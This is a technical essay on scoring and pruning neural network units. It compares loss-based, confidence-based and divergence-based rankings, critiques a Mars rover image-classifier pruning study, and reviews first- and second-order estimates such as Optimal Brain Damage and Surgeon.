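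One remedy is to cap the factor $1/p$ at a threshold $\tau$, as *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does during training. This replaces the loss by $1 - \tau p + \ln\tau$ wherever $p$ is below $1/\tau$, which makes the loss linear in $p$ for the worst mistakes. With $\tau = 1$, the loss becomes $1 - p$ for every value of $p$ and ranks units exactly as correct-class confidence does. The more common practice of clipping the gradient with respect to the network's weights is not a substitute. The paper cites an earlier result that in a linear model this amounts to clipping at the logits, which leaves outliers with too much influence.

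Zhang and Sabuncu instead propose a smooth family of losses,

$$L_q = \frac{1 - p^q}{q},$$

which approaches cross-entropy as $q$ goes to 0 and equals $1 - p$ at $q = 1$. The factor on the gradient of $p$ becomes $p^{\,q-1}$, which grows more slowly than $1/p$ as $p$ falls.

*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) describes another way to make training robust, using a loss that keeps larger gradients on examples the network already classifies correctly. Subtracting from the cross-entropy its average over all possible labels gives the mean logit minus the correct class's logit. With this loss as the target, a unit's importance is its contribution to the correct logit minus its mean contribution over the classes, which the previous section discussed for other reasons. This score gives the same weight to a given change in the logits whatever the value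 of $p$.

The next table applies these targets to units A and B. Its last column gives the percentage of wrong labels at which the helpful unit from the calculation above starts to look harmful.

| Target | Score of A (easy image) | Score of B (hard image) | Wrong labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.054 | 0.916 | 7% |
| Cross-entropy, $1/p$ capped at 10 | 0.054 | 0.300 | 10% |
| $L_q$ with $q = 0.7$ | 0.051 | 0.083 | 32% |
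| Cross-entropy, $1/p$ capped at 2 | 0.054 | 0.060 | 35% |
| Correct-class confidence | 0.050 | 0.030 | 50% |
| Correct logit minus mean over classes | 0.374 | 0.474 | 50% |

From the top of the table down to correct-class confidence, the measures become more tolerant of wrong labels, but B's lead shrinks, and that lead was the reason for using the loss. The measure in the last row seems to avoid this trade-off, but it gives full credit for raising the correct logit on images where the network is already certain and the increase changes nothing.

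Training experiments show the same tension, because hard examples carry much of the information as well as much of the noise. In the CIFAR-10 test, the network trained with mean absolute error reproduced only 8.1% of the wrong labels, but it also learned only 74.3% of the correctly labelled images, compared with 96.2% under cross-entropy. Zhang and Sabuncu found that, with clean labels in 100 classes, mean absolute error reached at most 38.29% test accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy exceeded that in seven.

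Li and colleagues fine-tuned language models on three kinds of task, using either cross-entropy or a loss of $-p$, to see when each works better. In mathematics, where the models already gave the training text a high average probability, $-p$ was much better. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it raised the average score on five benchmarks from 22.67% to 36.51%. Keeping cross-entropy but dropping every token with a probability below 0.2 did slightly better, at 38.16%. In medical reasoning, the two losses were about equal. On unfamiliar text puzzles, where the models initially gave the training text a probability of around 0.01, cross-entropy did better.

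These results make clipped or robust losses worth testing as ranking targets, but they do not show that such losses rank units better. People usually prune networks that already do well on their data, which resembles the mathematics case and would favour some form of clipping. The resemblance is loose because a bad example in training changes the network, and the damage can build up over many steps, while ranking keeps the network fixed, so a bad example only shifts an average.

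Choosing the threshold is also a different problem in ranking than in training. Ye and colleagues adjust the threshold throughout training because the gradients of clean and mislabelled examples keep shifting. Across five kinds of label noise on CIFAR-10, this gave an average accuracy of 74.03%, compared with 60.36% for a fixed threshold. In a finished network these gradients no longer shift, so one threshold could work for the whole ranking, though researchers would still have to choose it.

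*Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* proposes learning the equivalent of $q$ by gradient descent. In its experiment, $q$ rose from 0.5 to about 0.69 at every noise level shown, including zero. Zhang and Sabuncu had used a value close to this. The rise at zero noise is a reason for caution, because $L_q$ falls as $q$ rises for any fixed $p$ below 1. Gradient descent can therefore lower the loss by raising $q$ even when every label is correct.

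### Ranking without labels

Ranking neurons by loss requires labels. Ordinary text already contains them, but someone may have to label images from a rover or a hospital first.

An alternative is to compare the network's output after ablation with its own original output. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of methods that explain models by removing inputs, lists this target alongside the prediction and the ordinary loss. The survey notes that comparing a model with its own output measures influence on the output rather than on performance. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the original probabilities are $p_k$ and the probabilities after ablation are $q_k$, it is

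$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The example unit of the Mars rover network adds 1.5 to the drill-hole logit. The divergence is 0.273 whether the photograph shows a drill hole or a rock, but the unit's importance for the loss is +0.818 for the drill hole and −0.682 for the rock.

The three numbers are connected by the probability the network gives "drill hole", which is 0.636. If the label were "drill hole" 63.6% of the time, and one of the other classes the rest of the time, the unit's average importance would be $0.636 \times 0.818 - 0.364 \times 0.682$, which is 0.273. In general, the divergence is what the loss score would average to if the labels followed the network's probabilities. It is a good substitute for the loss when those probabilities are reliable, but not when the network is confidently wrong, and the loss weights those cases most heavily.

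The divergence is also never negative, so it cannot identify harmful units. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) approximates the divergence for small changes as half the variance of the changes in the logits, with each class weighted by its original probability. This gives 0.260 for the example unit. Because the variance depends on the square of the changes, the gradient of the divergence at the network's present state is zero for every unit. A first-order estimate, which takes the least computation, would therefore rank all units equal.

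Two recent works on pruning language models use the divergence within these limits. *NIRVANA* (2025) uses it to choose the text on which to score units. The method prunes the same model once for each candidate batch of text and keeps the batch whose pruned model diverges least from the original on other text. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) uses it to measure the importance of features, which are directions in a model's activations learned by a second network called a sparse autoencoder. Ablating features that survived pruning caused nearly the same average divergence as ablating features that did not, with a difference of at most 1.2%. This suggests that the two groups influence the output by similar amounts, but it does not show whether either group improved the model's predictions.

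### Better calibration with the same decisions

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Better calibration lowers the loss, so a unit can rank high without ever changing the network's answer. This looks like a flaw to someone who cares only about accuracy.

In a two-class network, a unit that halves the difference between the logits can lower the confidence in the chosen class from 0.95 to 0.81 without changing the choice. The unit raises the loss by 0.155 when the choice is right and lowers it by 1.317 when the choice is wrong. Its average importance to the loss is therefore positive if more than 10.5% of the network's choices are wrong, in which case 0.95 was too confident. Measured by correct-class confidence, the unit's importance is −0.137 when the choice is right and +0.137 when it is wrong, so the average is positive only if the network is wrong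 more than half the time.

The difference arises because a network that is right 80% of the time has its lowest expected loss when it reports a confidence of 0.8, but its highest expected correct-class confidence when it reports 1. A ranking by confidence therefore favours units that make the network overconfident. This also explains the calculation about wrong labels, since a confidence of 0.95 is too high when more than 7.2% of the labels contradict the network.

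*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) examines units of this kind, called entropy neurons, in the last layer of models including GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B. These neurons have large output weights but write in directions that barely affect the logits directly. Their output increases the size of the model's internal state. The final normalisation then divides by that size, which shrinks all the logits and flattens the probabilities. Ablating these neurons changes the model's confidence but seldom the token it predicts. A method that measures a neuron's contribution by its direct effect on the logits would miss most of this, because it skips the normalisation.

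One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when it is confidently wrong. When the input contained a repeated passage, the model became very confident in its predictions and the neuron became more active. Holding the neuron at its earlier average cut the output's entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, by up to 70%. Stolfo and colleagues interpret this as hedging against confident errors. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, although these neurons did not explain the difference in confidence between the two models.

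Whether such neurons should rank high depends on how people use the model. A language model usually draws its next token at random from its probabilities, so flattening those probabilities changes the text it produces. A classifier that reports only its top class would work just as well without these neurons.

For classifiers, Oikarinen and Weng average a unit's effect on accuracy with its effect on the loss, each as a fraction of the network's total. Before computing the losses, they apply temperature calibration, which divides all the logits by one constant so that the confidences fit the data better. Refitting this constant after each ablation would give a score of zero to a unit that only rescales the logits by the same factor on every image. A unit that lowers confidence more on some inputs than on others, like the neuron in GPT-2 Small, would keep part of its score. Neither A nor B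 changes a decision, so the accuracy term is zero for both, and B still ranks far above A under this measure.

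## The 2022 study of Mars rover images

Lundstrom and colleagues developed the loss ranking with planetary rovers in mind. A network that runs on a rover has to be small, and engineers will want to know how it reaches its answers before they rely on it. The study used attributions to explain individual units and to choose which ones to remove.

### The network and its photographs

The network was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, in a version with 58.3 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). About 94% of them are in the dense layers near the output, where each unit connects to every unit in the layer before. Lundstrom and colleagues trained the network on 1,132 photographs in five classes, or about 51,500 parameters per photograph. It correctly classified 91.6% of the training photographs and 84.2% of the test photographs. A network this large for its task probably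 has many units it can do without, so if it stays accurate after heavy pruning, that is only weak evidence that the ranking of its units is good.

The photographs came from NASA's Curiosity rover. *Mars Image Content Classification* (Wagstaff, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a set of 2,900 images in 19 classes, with 836 images in the study's five classes. Three volunteers labelled each image, and experts settled disagreements. When an image showed more than one class, the volunteers followed an order of priority to choose the label. A close-up of a drilled rock therefore has only one label, and the loss treats confidence in the other class it shows as an error.

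Lundstrom and colleagues used 1,449 images, well over the original 836. Their training set alone had 206 images of drill holes, while the original set has 65. The extra images were probably flipped or rotated copies. Wagstaff and colleagues made such copies to enlarge their own training set, two of each image from the cameras on the rover's mast and five of each image from the camera on its arm.

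Wagstaff and colleagues kept such copies out of their test set and divided the images by Martian day, so they tested the classifier on newer photographs than those it was trained on. Lundstrom and colleagues divided their images at random. If the pool they divided already included the copies, a test image with two other versions had about a 95% chance of having at least one of them in the training set. The test accuracy of 84.2% may therefore overestimate the classifier's accuracy on new photographs.

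### Reading a unit's class map

To explain what a unit does, Lundstrom and colleagues computed its expected attribution to each class, separately for photographs of each true class. If $p_c$ is the confidence in class $c$ and $t$ is the true class, this is

$$E_j(c \mid t) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\,h_j(x)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial h_j}\big(\alpha h(x)\big)\,d\alpha \;\Big|\; y=t\right].$$

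The result is a five-by-five map, with a row for each true class and a column for each class the network can predict. Each row sums to zero because the five confidences always sum to 1. The diagonal holds the unit's contributions to the correct class.

Lundstrom and colleagues interpret a high-ranked unit as one that supports the correct class or suppresses wrong ones, and a low-ranked unit as one that does the reverse. The example unit from the earlier sections can do both. In the first case below, it is active only on photographs of drill holes. In the second, it is equally active on every photograph, and the network always produces the same five logits. The values come from this invented example, not from the rover network.

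| Version of the unit | Photograph shows | Attribution to "drill hole" | Attribution to "close-up rock" | Attribution to the other three classes | Contribution to lowering the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | Drill hole | +0.341 | −0.158 | −0.183 | +0.863 |
| Selective | Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always active | Drill hole | +0.341 | −0.158 | −0.183 | +0.863 |
| Always active | Anything else | +0.341 | −0.158 | −0.183 | −0.637 |

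The two versions have the same top row in their maps and differ only on photographs of things other than drill holes. In the study's training set, where 18% of the photographs showed drill holes, the selective version would have a rank of +0.157 and the always-active version a rank of −0.364. If drill holes made up 8% of the photographs, as they do across the five classes in the original set, the ranks would be +0.067 and −0.520. Any copies in the training set therefore changed how much each class counted, which affected the ranking as well as the accuracy figures.

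The map also contains information that the rank discards. A unit that helps the network recognize rocks but harms its recognition of landscapes would have large positive and negative entries in its map, even if its rank were near zero.

### The distribution of ranks

Most units in the rover network had ranks near zero. A long tail of units had high positive ranks, and few were clearly negative.

Completeness explains part of this pattern. If the network gave each class a confidence of 0.2 with the whole layer at zero, the ranks in the layer could sum to at most 1.61, the limit given in the previous section. For 3,894 units, the number in one of the study's pruning tests, the average rank could then be at most 0.0004. With few negative ranks to offset the positive ones, most ranks had to be small. The long tail, in which a minority of units accounted for much of the reduction in loss, is a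 finding about this network and does not follow from completeness.

The small overlap between the top 5% of units for each class doesn't show that units specialise, because five lists drawn at random would also overlap very little. If each list were an independent random 5% of units, 90% of the units on at least one list would be on only one. The small overlap does rule out a single group of units that ranks highest for every class. Showing specialisation would require either an overlap smaller than chance predicts or evidence that removing one class's units harms that class more than the others.

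### Removing the units that support "drill hole"

In a test of this kind, Lundstrom and colleagues removed the 400 units that most supported "drill hole". The network's accuracy on drill holes fell to zero, while its accuracy on the other four classes stayed intact.

The result for drill holes is strong evidence that the attributions found units the class depended on. The result for the other classes is partly expected. If the 400 units only raised the drill-hole logit, removing them would make the network answer "drill hole" less often. That cannot turn a correct answer of "sun" or "close-up rock" into a mistake, and it could correct some wrong answers of "drill hole". The test also shows that the other classes did not depend much on these units, as they might have in a network whose units each served several classes.

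The test is stronger evidence for the class maps than for the overall loss ranking, because it selected units by their contribution to one class. The difference between confidence and loss also matters less on photographs of a single class than across a mixed data set.

### Removing units in order of rank

To test the overall ranking, Lundstrom and colleagues removed 3,894 live units (those active on at least some photographs) in three orders: best first, worst first and at random. If the ranking is informative, removing the best units first should lower accuracy sooner than random removal does, and removing the worst first should lower it later.

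Leaving out the dead units makes the comparison fairer, because removing them changes nothing and would have made the worst-first order look better. Random order is still a weak baseline. When much of a network's performance depends on a minority of units, random removal soon includes some of them, so any score that ranks most of them near the top will do better. Ranking by average activation might do that without using gradients or labels.

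In a harsher test, Lundstrom and colleagues masked 95% of the units in three layers by setting their outputs to zero, then retrained the network.

| State of the network | Accuracy on training photographs |
|---|---|
| Before pruning | 91.6% |
| 95% of units masked in three layers | 56.7% |
| After retraining | 88.9% |

With five classes, random guessing would give 20% accuracy, so the remaining units kept a good part of the network's ability even before retraining. After masking, though, the network misclassified about 395 of the 1,037 training photographs it had classified correctly before. Retraining corrected all but about 31 of these errors.

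These accuracies come from the training photographs, and retraining adjusts the remaining weights to fit those same photographs. A high score afterwards may therefore mean only that the smaller network could learn them again. The full network scored 7.4 points lower on test photographs than on training photographs, and the gap after pruning could be larger or smaller. Retraining can also make up for a poor choice of units, so the recovery would support the ranking only if a network that kept a random 5% of its units recovered less.

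The paper also gives the retrained network's accuracy as 95.3%, which conflicts with 88.9%. Pruning lowered training accuracy by 2.7 points if 88.9% is correct, but the pruned network did 3.7 points better than the original if 95.3% is correct. Either result would be plausible after further training.

A difference of this size would have been hard to detect even in a test on separate photographs, because only 317 of the 1,449 images were outside the training set. An accuracy of 84.2% on 317 independent photographs has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, and flipped copies would widen it.

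Accuracy is also an incomplete test of a ranking meant to preserve the loss. The public search tool that Wagstaff and colleagues describe shows only labels that the classifier assigns with a confidence of at least 0.9. If pruning lowered the classifier's confidence below that threshold on many photographs, searches would return far fewer of them, even if every label stayed the same. Measuring the pruned rover network's loss, or the share of its answers that reached 0.9 confidence, would have tested what the ranking was designed to preserve.

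### A sign error in the sum rule

The swapped terms in the paper's sum rule, noted in the previous section, contradict its definition of attribution. For example, if a network's output equals the activation of its only unit, and that activation rises from 0 to 1, the definition gives the unit an attribution of +1, but the printed rule requires −1. The error would matter only if the code used the printed rule to set the sign. The ranking would then be reversed, and the unit with the highest score would be the most harmful one. The later paper by Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn prints the rule correctly.

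### The comparisons the study leaves out

Lundstrom and colleagues never compare the ranking by loss with a ranking by correct-class confidence, so their argument for using the loss is untested in the rover network. The comparison would have taken little extra computation. The two gradients differ only by the factor $-1/p$, so a single set of backward passes could have produced both rankings.

The study also does not compare its ranking with the common practice of removing the units with the smallest weights. *SInGE* provides such a comparison for a different network, a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10. To score a neuron, it shrinks the neuron's weights towards zero in steps, multiplies the size of the weights by the size of the gradient at each step, and adds up the products. The network's accuracy was 93.46% before pruning, and the table gives its accuracy after pruning without any retraining.

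| Score used for pruning | 75% of parameters removed | 85% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | 42.35% | 19.13% | 10.00% |
| Gradient | 77.68% | 28.31% | 10.00% |
| Weight magnitude times gradient | 92.36% | 90.28% | 10.00% |
| Summed along the path to zero | 93.23% | 92.80% | 85.38% |

Weight magnitude did so badly here that beating it would have shown little about the rover ranking either. A single gradient multiplied by the weights is a stronger baseline. It came within one point of the path method at 75% pruning and fell to chance only at 90%, which suggests that following a path helps mainly when pruning is severe. The 95% masking in the rover study was severe in this sense, but the result does not carry over directly because *SInGE* changes weights instead of activations, uses the gradient of the network's output instead of the loss, and ignores sign.

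### Later work

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn built directly on the rover study when they ranked the units of ResNet-152, and their test on lemons follows its class-by-class method. However, they did not repeat its ranking by loss. The two studies also use different paths, networks and photographs, so comparing them cannot show which target is better.

They also extended the class map from whole images to parts of images by counting only the attribution that reaches a unit from the pixels in a chosen patch. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they ranked the units of a convolutional layer by their attribution from a patch around the right-hand light and removed the top 1%. The network's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996, and the attributions moved to the left-hand light. The removed units had carried evidence from the right-hand light, as their scores indicated, but the network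 did not need it because the left-hand light supplied the same evidence. Similarly, in rover photographs that contain several rocks, a unit with a high attribution may be easy to replace.

Other researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where Wagstaff and colleagues built their classifiers, have since taken a different approach to explanation. In *Interactive Mars Image Content-Based Search with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Vasu, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on Curiosity images. It bases its decisions on learned prototypes, so users can inspect the evidence behind each photograph's label. The team planned to replace the public search tool's existing classifier with this one. The method doesn't score hidden units, so it doesn't test the loss ranking.

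## Estimating the loss without a neuron

The surest way to measure a unit's importance is to remove it, run the network over the whole data set again and see how much the loss rises. With $n$ units and $p$ examples, this takes $np$ runs on single examples, or about 4.4 million for the 3,894 live units and 1,132 training photographs of the rover study. Storing the activations of earlier layers saves some work when the removed unit is in a later layer. But removing a unit changes the importance of those that remain. Pruning half of the rover units one at a time, with fresh scores after each removal, would take about 5.7 million passes over the full set of photographs.

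Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, give several reasons why a unit's weights can be a misleading measure of its importance. A unit may have large outgoing weights whose effects cancel. The units that receive its output may already be near the limit of their range, or may have little influence themselves. And if a unit's activation hardly varies, a constant could replace it.

### A gate on each unit

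Mozer and Smolensky's alternative puts an imaginary gate $\alpha_i$ on the output of each unit, so that a unit $j$ in the next layer computes

$$h_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,\alpha_i\,h_i\Big),$$

where $w_{ji}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$. A gate of 1 leaves the unit as it is, and a gate of 0 removes it. Closing the gate changes $\alpha_i$ by −1, so if the error $E$ changed at a constant rate along the way, the unit's importance would be

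$$E(\alpha_i=0)-E(\alpha_i=1)\;\approx\;-\left.\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i}\right|_{\alpha_i=1}.$$

On a single example, the chain rule turns the right-hand side into $-h_i\,\partial E/\partial h_i$, the activation times the gradient with a minus sign that makes useful units positive. This is the first-order estimate described earlier. For a filter, the gate multiplies the whole map of activations, so the score sums this product over all positions. One backward pass per example scores every unit. The gates stay at 1, so the network doesn't need to include them.

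Mozer and Smolensky tried this on a small network with four inputs. The first input alone determined the right output, and the others had correlations of 0.6, 0.2 and 0 with it. The weights on the inputs were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, in the same order as the correlations, although the network needed only the first input. Exact removal gave the first input an importance of 5.36 and the others almost none. The gate estimate was 0.46 for the first input and between −0.03 and 0.01 for the others, so it was largest for the right input but less than a tenth of the true value.

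### When the error is already small

This kind of shortfall is expected in a trained network, because once an output is close to its target, closing a gate slightly barely changes the error, even if closing it completely would ruin the output. If this lowered every score by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same, but a second experiment shows that the ranking can change.

The task had four on/off inputs, A to D. The output should be on when A and B are both on (the rule) or when all four inputs are off (the exception). The network had two hidden units, and training led one to respond to the rule and the other to the exception. The rule alone gives the right answer in 15 of the 16 cases. The exception alone is right in 12, because it misses the four cases in which A and B are on. The table shows the average estimates.

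| Error measure used for scoring | Rule unit | Exception unit |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 1.49 | 0.17 |
| Squared error | 0.029 | 0.033 |

With squared error, the exception unit ranks first. For a target $t$ and an output $o$, the slope of $(t-o)^2$ has size $2|t-o|$, which shrinks to zero as the output approaches the target, while the slope of $|t-o|$ has size 1 at any distance. The network always learned the exception last, so the exception had the largest remaining error, and its slope under squared error was larger than the slopes of the other fifteen cases combined. For example, if fifteen outputs each miss their targets by 0.02, their slopes sum to 0.6, while one output that misses by 0.35 has a slope of 0.7.

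The problem comes from using the slope, not from squared error itself. Outputs ranged from −1 to 1, so if removing a unit flipped the output on each "on" case it handles, each flip would add 4 to the squared error. Measuring the increase in error after removing each unit would then give 16 for the rule unit and 4 for the exception unit.

Mozer and Smolensky addressed the problem by training with squared error and scoring with absolute error, which required a separate backward pass. Absolute error decreases linearly with correct-class confidence, so they were in effect ranking units by their contribution to confidence, and they lost the extra weight that squared error gives to large mistakes. The estimate can still fall far below a unit's true importance, because the output unit's squashing function flattens near the ends of its range.

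### Cross-entropy flattens too

The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct logit has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the correct-class confidence, so it also approaches zero on examples the network has learned. Suppose one unit in a two-class network supplies the whole margin between the two logits. With a margin of 6, the loss is 0.0025. Without the unit, both classes get probability 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The unit's true importance is 0.691, but the first-order estimate, the margin times the slope, is only 6 × 0.0025, or 0.015. The next table shows the same calculation for smaller margins, with a last column that adds a correction from the second derivative.

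| Margin the unit supplies | Correct-class confidence | True importance | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.380 | 0.269 | 0.367 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.566 | 0.238 | 0.448 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.675 | 0.072 | 0.213 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.691 | 0.015 | 0.059 |

The first-order estimate peaks at a margin of about 1.28, where the confidence is 78%. Beyond that point, the estimate falls as the unit contributes more, which can reverse a ranking. For example, if another unit adds only 0.1 to the margin on an image where the network ends up at 50%, its first-order estimate is 0.050, close to its true importance of 0.051. It would rank above the unit that supplies the margin of 6, even though that unit is more than 13 times as important.

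Integrated gradients recover the full 0.691, because the path from zero passes through the small margins where the slope is large. A coarse version that uses only five gradients, taken at the midpoints of five equal steps, still gives 0.675.

### Second derivatives

There is a further problem with first-order scores on the training data. Closing a unit's gate slightly has the same effect as shrinking all its outgoing weights by the same fraction, so with the gate at 1,

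$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i} = \sum_j w_{ji}\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ji}}.$$

If training has reached a minimum of the loss, every derivative on the right is zero. The average first-order score is then zero for every unit, useful or not, because positive scores on some examples cancel negative scores on others. Training usually stops short of an exact minimum, but the average scores then depend on where it stopped as well as on what the units do. Scoring on separate data, or with a different error from the one used in training, avoids the exact cancellation. Some methods square the scores before averaging them, which prevents cancellation but loses their sign.

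Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, made the vanishing gradient their starting point. They pruned single weights, and expanded the change in error from changing each weight $u_k$ by $\delta u_k$:

$$\delta E \approx \sum_k g_k\,\delta u_k + \tfrac12\sum_k h_{kk}\,\delta u_k^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{k\neq l} h_{kl}\,\delta u_k\,\delta u_l .$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient and the $h_{kl}$ are the second derivatives, which form the Hessian matrix. The first sum is zero at a minimum. Le Cun and colleagues also dropped the last sum, because the full matrix for their network of about 2,600 weights would have had 6.5 million entries. Deleting a weight means $\delta u_k=-u_k$, so its score is $h_{kk}u_k^2/2$. Computing these scores takes about as much work as computing the gradient. The scores are never negative at a minimum, so they cannot identify a harmful weight.

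On a network that reads handwritten digits, the predicted rise in error matched the real one until Le Cun and colleagues had deleted about 800 weights, or 30%. After that, the neglected terms became too large. Deleting weights in order of their predicted effect still raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first. In an earlier network with 10,000 weights, they used the scores to decide to remove the whole second-to-last layer. The squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by 50% on new digits, yet the network misclassified fewer of the new digits. They took this as a sign that squared error was not the best objective for the task, and it also shows that a good estimate of the loss may be a poor guide to accuracy.

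The dropped sum describes how weights interact. Suppose two weights both equal 1, each with a second derivative of 1, and their cross term is 0.9 because they have similar effects. Optimal Brain Damage gives each weight a score of 0.5 and predicts that deleting both will increase the loss by 1.0. With the cross term, the predicted increase is 1.9.

Optimal Brain Surgeon uses the whole Hessian $H$, and also lets the other weights adjust after each deletion. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, derive the rise in error after the best adjustment:

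$$L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}} .$$

In the example, this gives each weight a score of only 0.095, because the remaining weight can grow from 1 to 1.9 and make up for most of the removed weight's contribution. Unlike importance as defined so far, this score allows the rest of the network to compensate. It suits someone who plans to retrain after pruning, but it understates how much the network currently relies on the weight.

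Hassibi and Stork compared the methods on a nine-weight network trained to detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. Pruning by size, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each deleted a different weight. After the deletion by Optimal Brain Surgeon, the network still solved the task without retraining. After either of the other deletions, it could not relearn the task. From some other starting points, the simpler methods also deleted the right weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time. But its computation grows with the number of examples times the square of the number of weights, and for the 58.3 million parameters of the rover network, the matrix would have 3.4 quadrillion entries.

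Sun, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Brain Apoptosis*, keep the interactions without building the matrix. For each weight $k$, they use extra forward and backward passes to compute the sum of $h_{kl}u_ku_l$ over all weights $l$. A unit's score is the sum of its weights' scores. With the usual factor of one half, each of the two weights in the example would score 0.95, for the correct total of 1.9. However, the sum over $l$ describes the effect of shrinking all the weights together rather than deleting one.

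Sun and colleagues tested which estimate comes closest to exact removal by masking the filters in the early layers of ResNet-32 one at a time and recording the change in loss. They trained this image classifier on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the measured change, first as an average of the correlations within each layer, then as a single correlation across all layers without rescaling.

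| Score | CIFAR-10, within layers | CIFAR-100, within layers | CIFAR-10, across layers | CIFAR-100, across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | 0.289 | 0.271 | −0.187 | −0.247 |
| First-order | 0.409 | 0.292 | 0.080 | −0.157 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.347 | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.275 |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | 0.362 | 0.304 | 0.360 | 0.222 |
| Optimal Brain Apoptosis | 0.421 | 0.443 | 0.379 | 0.444 |

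Even the best method agrees only moderately with exact removal. The first-order score is nearly as good within the layers of the CIFAR-10 network, but almost useless for comparing units in different layers. Rescaling the scores to make layers comparable fixes much of this, and the choice of rescaling can matter more than which derivative is used. When Sun and colleagues divided each layer's scores by the layer's maximum, the first-order correlation on CIFAR-100 rose from −0.157 to 0.457, compared with 0.500 for their own method. Under another rescaling, Optimal Brain Damage had the highest correlation, at 0.541.

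The extra passes took 2.07 seconds per step on ResNet-32, where an ordinary training step took 0.33 seconds, and 4.03 seconds on a larger image transformer, where an ordinary step took 0.25. The benefit after pruning and fine-tuning was small. With a ResNet-50's computation halved, ImageNet accuracy was 75.62%, compared with 75.26% for the first-order score and 75.12% for weight magnitude.

Second derivatives do not solve the saturation problem either, because they too describe the loss only near the network's current state. In the two-class example, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is $p(1-p)$, which approaches zero along with the slope. At a margin of 6, the second-order estimate is 0.059, less than a tenth of the true importance. Sun and colleagues had a related problem when they pruned single weights instead of filters. Some gradients were zero, so they added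 each weight's magnitude to its score. Vanished gradients may also explain why the plain first-order score failed so early in that test. Deleting 10% of a ResNet-20's weights by that score cut its accuracy from 91% to 11%, while deleting the 10% with the smallest magnitudes left it at 90.66%.

### Shrinking a neuron's weights to zero

The score that *SInGE* gives a neuron, introduced in the previous section, is

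$$\sum_{s=0}^{S}\|\mu^s W\|\;\|\nabla_{\mu^s W}F\| ,$$

where $W$ stands for the neuron's weights, $\mu$ is a factor slightly below 1, $F$ is the network's output and the double bars denote the length of a vector. With $\mu = 0.95$, the value used for CIFAR-10, the weights halve about every 14 steps. Each step removes 5% of what is left, so the sum approximates an integral up to a constant factor. For several of the neurons that *SInGE* plots, the gradient rose steeply as the weights approached zero. The slope in the two-class example behaves the same way, growing from 0.0025 to 0.5 as the margin falls from 6 to 0.

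The lengths in this formula discard the sign of the slope, and without that step the method would have little point. Integrating the signed slope of the loss while closing one unit's gate and leaving the others open would give the total change, $E(\alpha_i=0)-E(\alpha_i=1)$. Exact removal gives the same number with a single run per example, instead of dozens of gradients. Integrating the signed slope saves computation only when one path serves all the units at once, as with integrated gradients over a whole layer. Because *SInGE* ignores sign, it measures all the movement along the path, so a neuron scores high if shrinking it first raises the output and then lowers it again, even when the two changes cancel.

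This takes considerable computation, because each neuron needs its own series of gradients, and *SInGE* recomputes the scores after every removal. *SInGE* keeps the computation manageable by using random batches of 64 training images, which makes the scores noisier.

Part of the method's large lead at 90% pruning, described in the previous section, may come from fine-tuning rather than from the scores, because *SInGE* probably mislabels some of its results. It gives 85.38% both as the accuracy without fine-tuning and as the accuracy after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning spread through the pruning. It also gives 77.2% both as the accuracy of a variant without the weight magnitudes and as the accuracy after fine-tuning only at the end.

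### Units that back each other up

Even exact removal can understate the importance of units that can stand in for one another. Suppose that two units each supply 3 of the margin of 6. Removing either one leaves a margin of 3 and raises the loss by only 0.046, but removing both raises it by 0.691. With six units that each supply 1, the six separate increases sum to 0.025. This can happen even when the units are not copies of each other, as long as they all increase the margin on an example that the network already classifies well.

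*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compares two ways of ranking the components of small transformers, the type of network used for language models. Each network had 20 components, with four attention heads and one feed-forward layer in each of its four layers. Ye trained the networks to reverse or sort sequences of three to seven numbers and tested them on sequences of eight to eleven. One ranking used the size of the loss gradient with respect to a component's weights, and the other used the drop in accuracy after replacing the component's output with its average. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting, and in one sorting network it was −0.18.

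Ye calls a component a "gradient bloat" if it ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by removal, and a "hidden hero" if it ranks at least six places lower. In the sorting networks, removing the bloats one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. These effects varied widely across the ten networks. In one, removing the bloats one at a time lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and removing them together lowered it by 14. In another, the single removals slightly improved accuracy, but the joint removal reduced it from 73% to zero.

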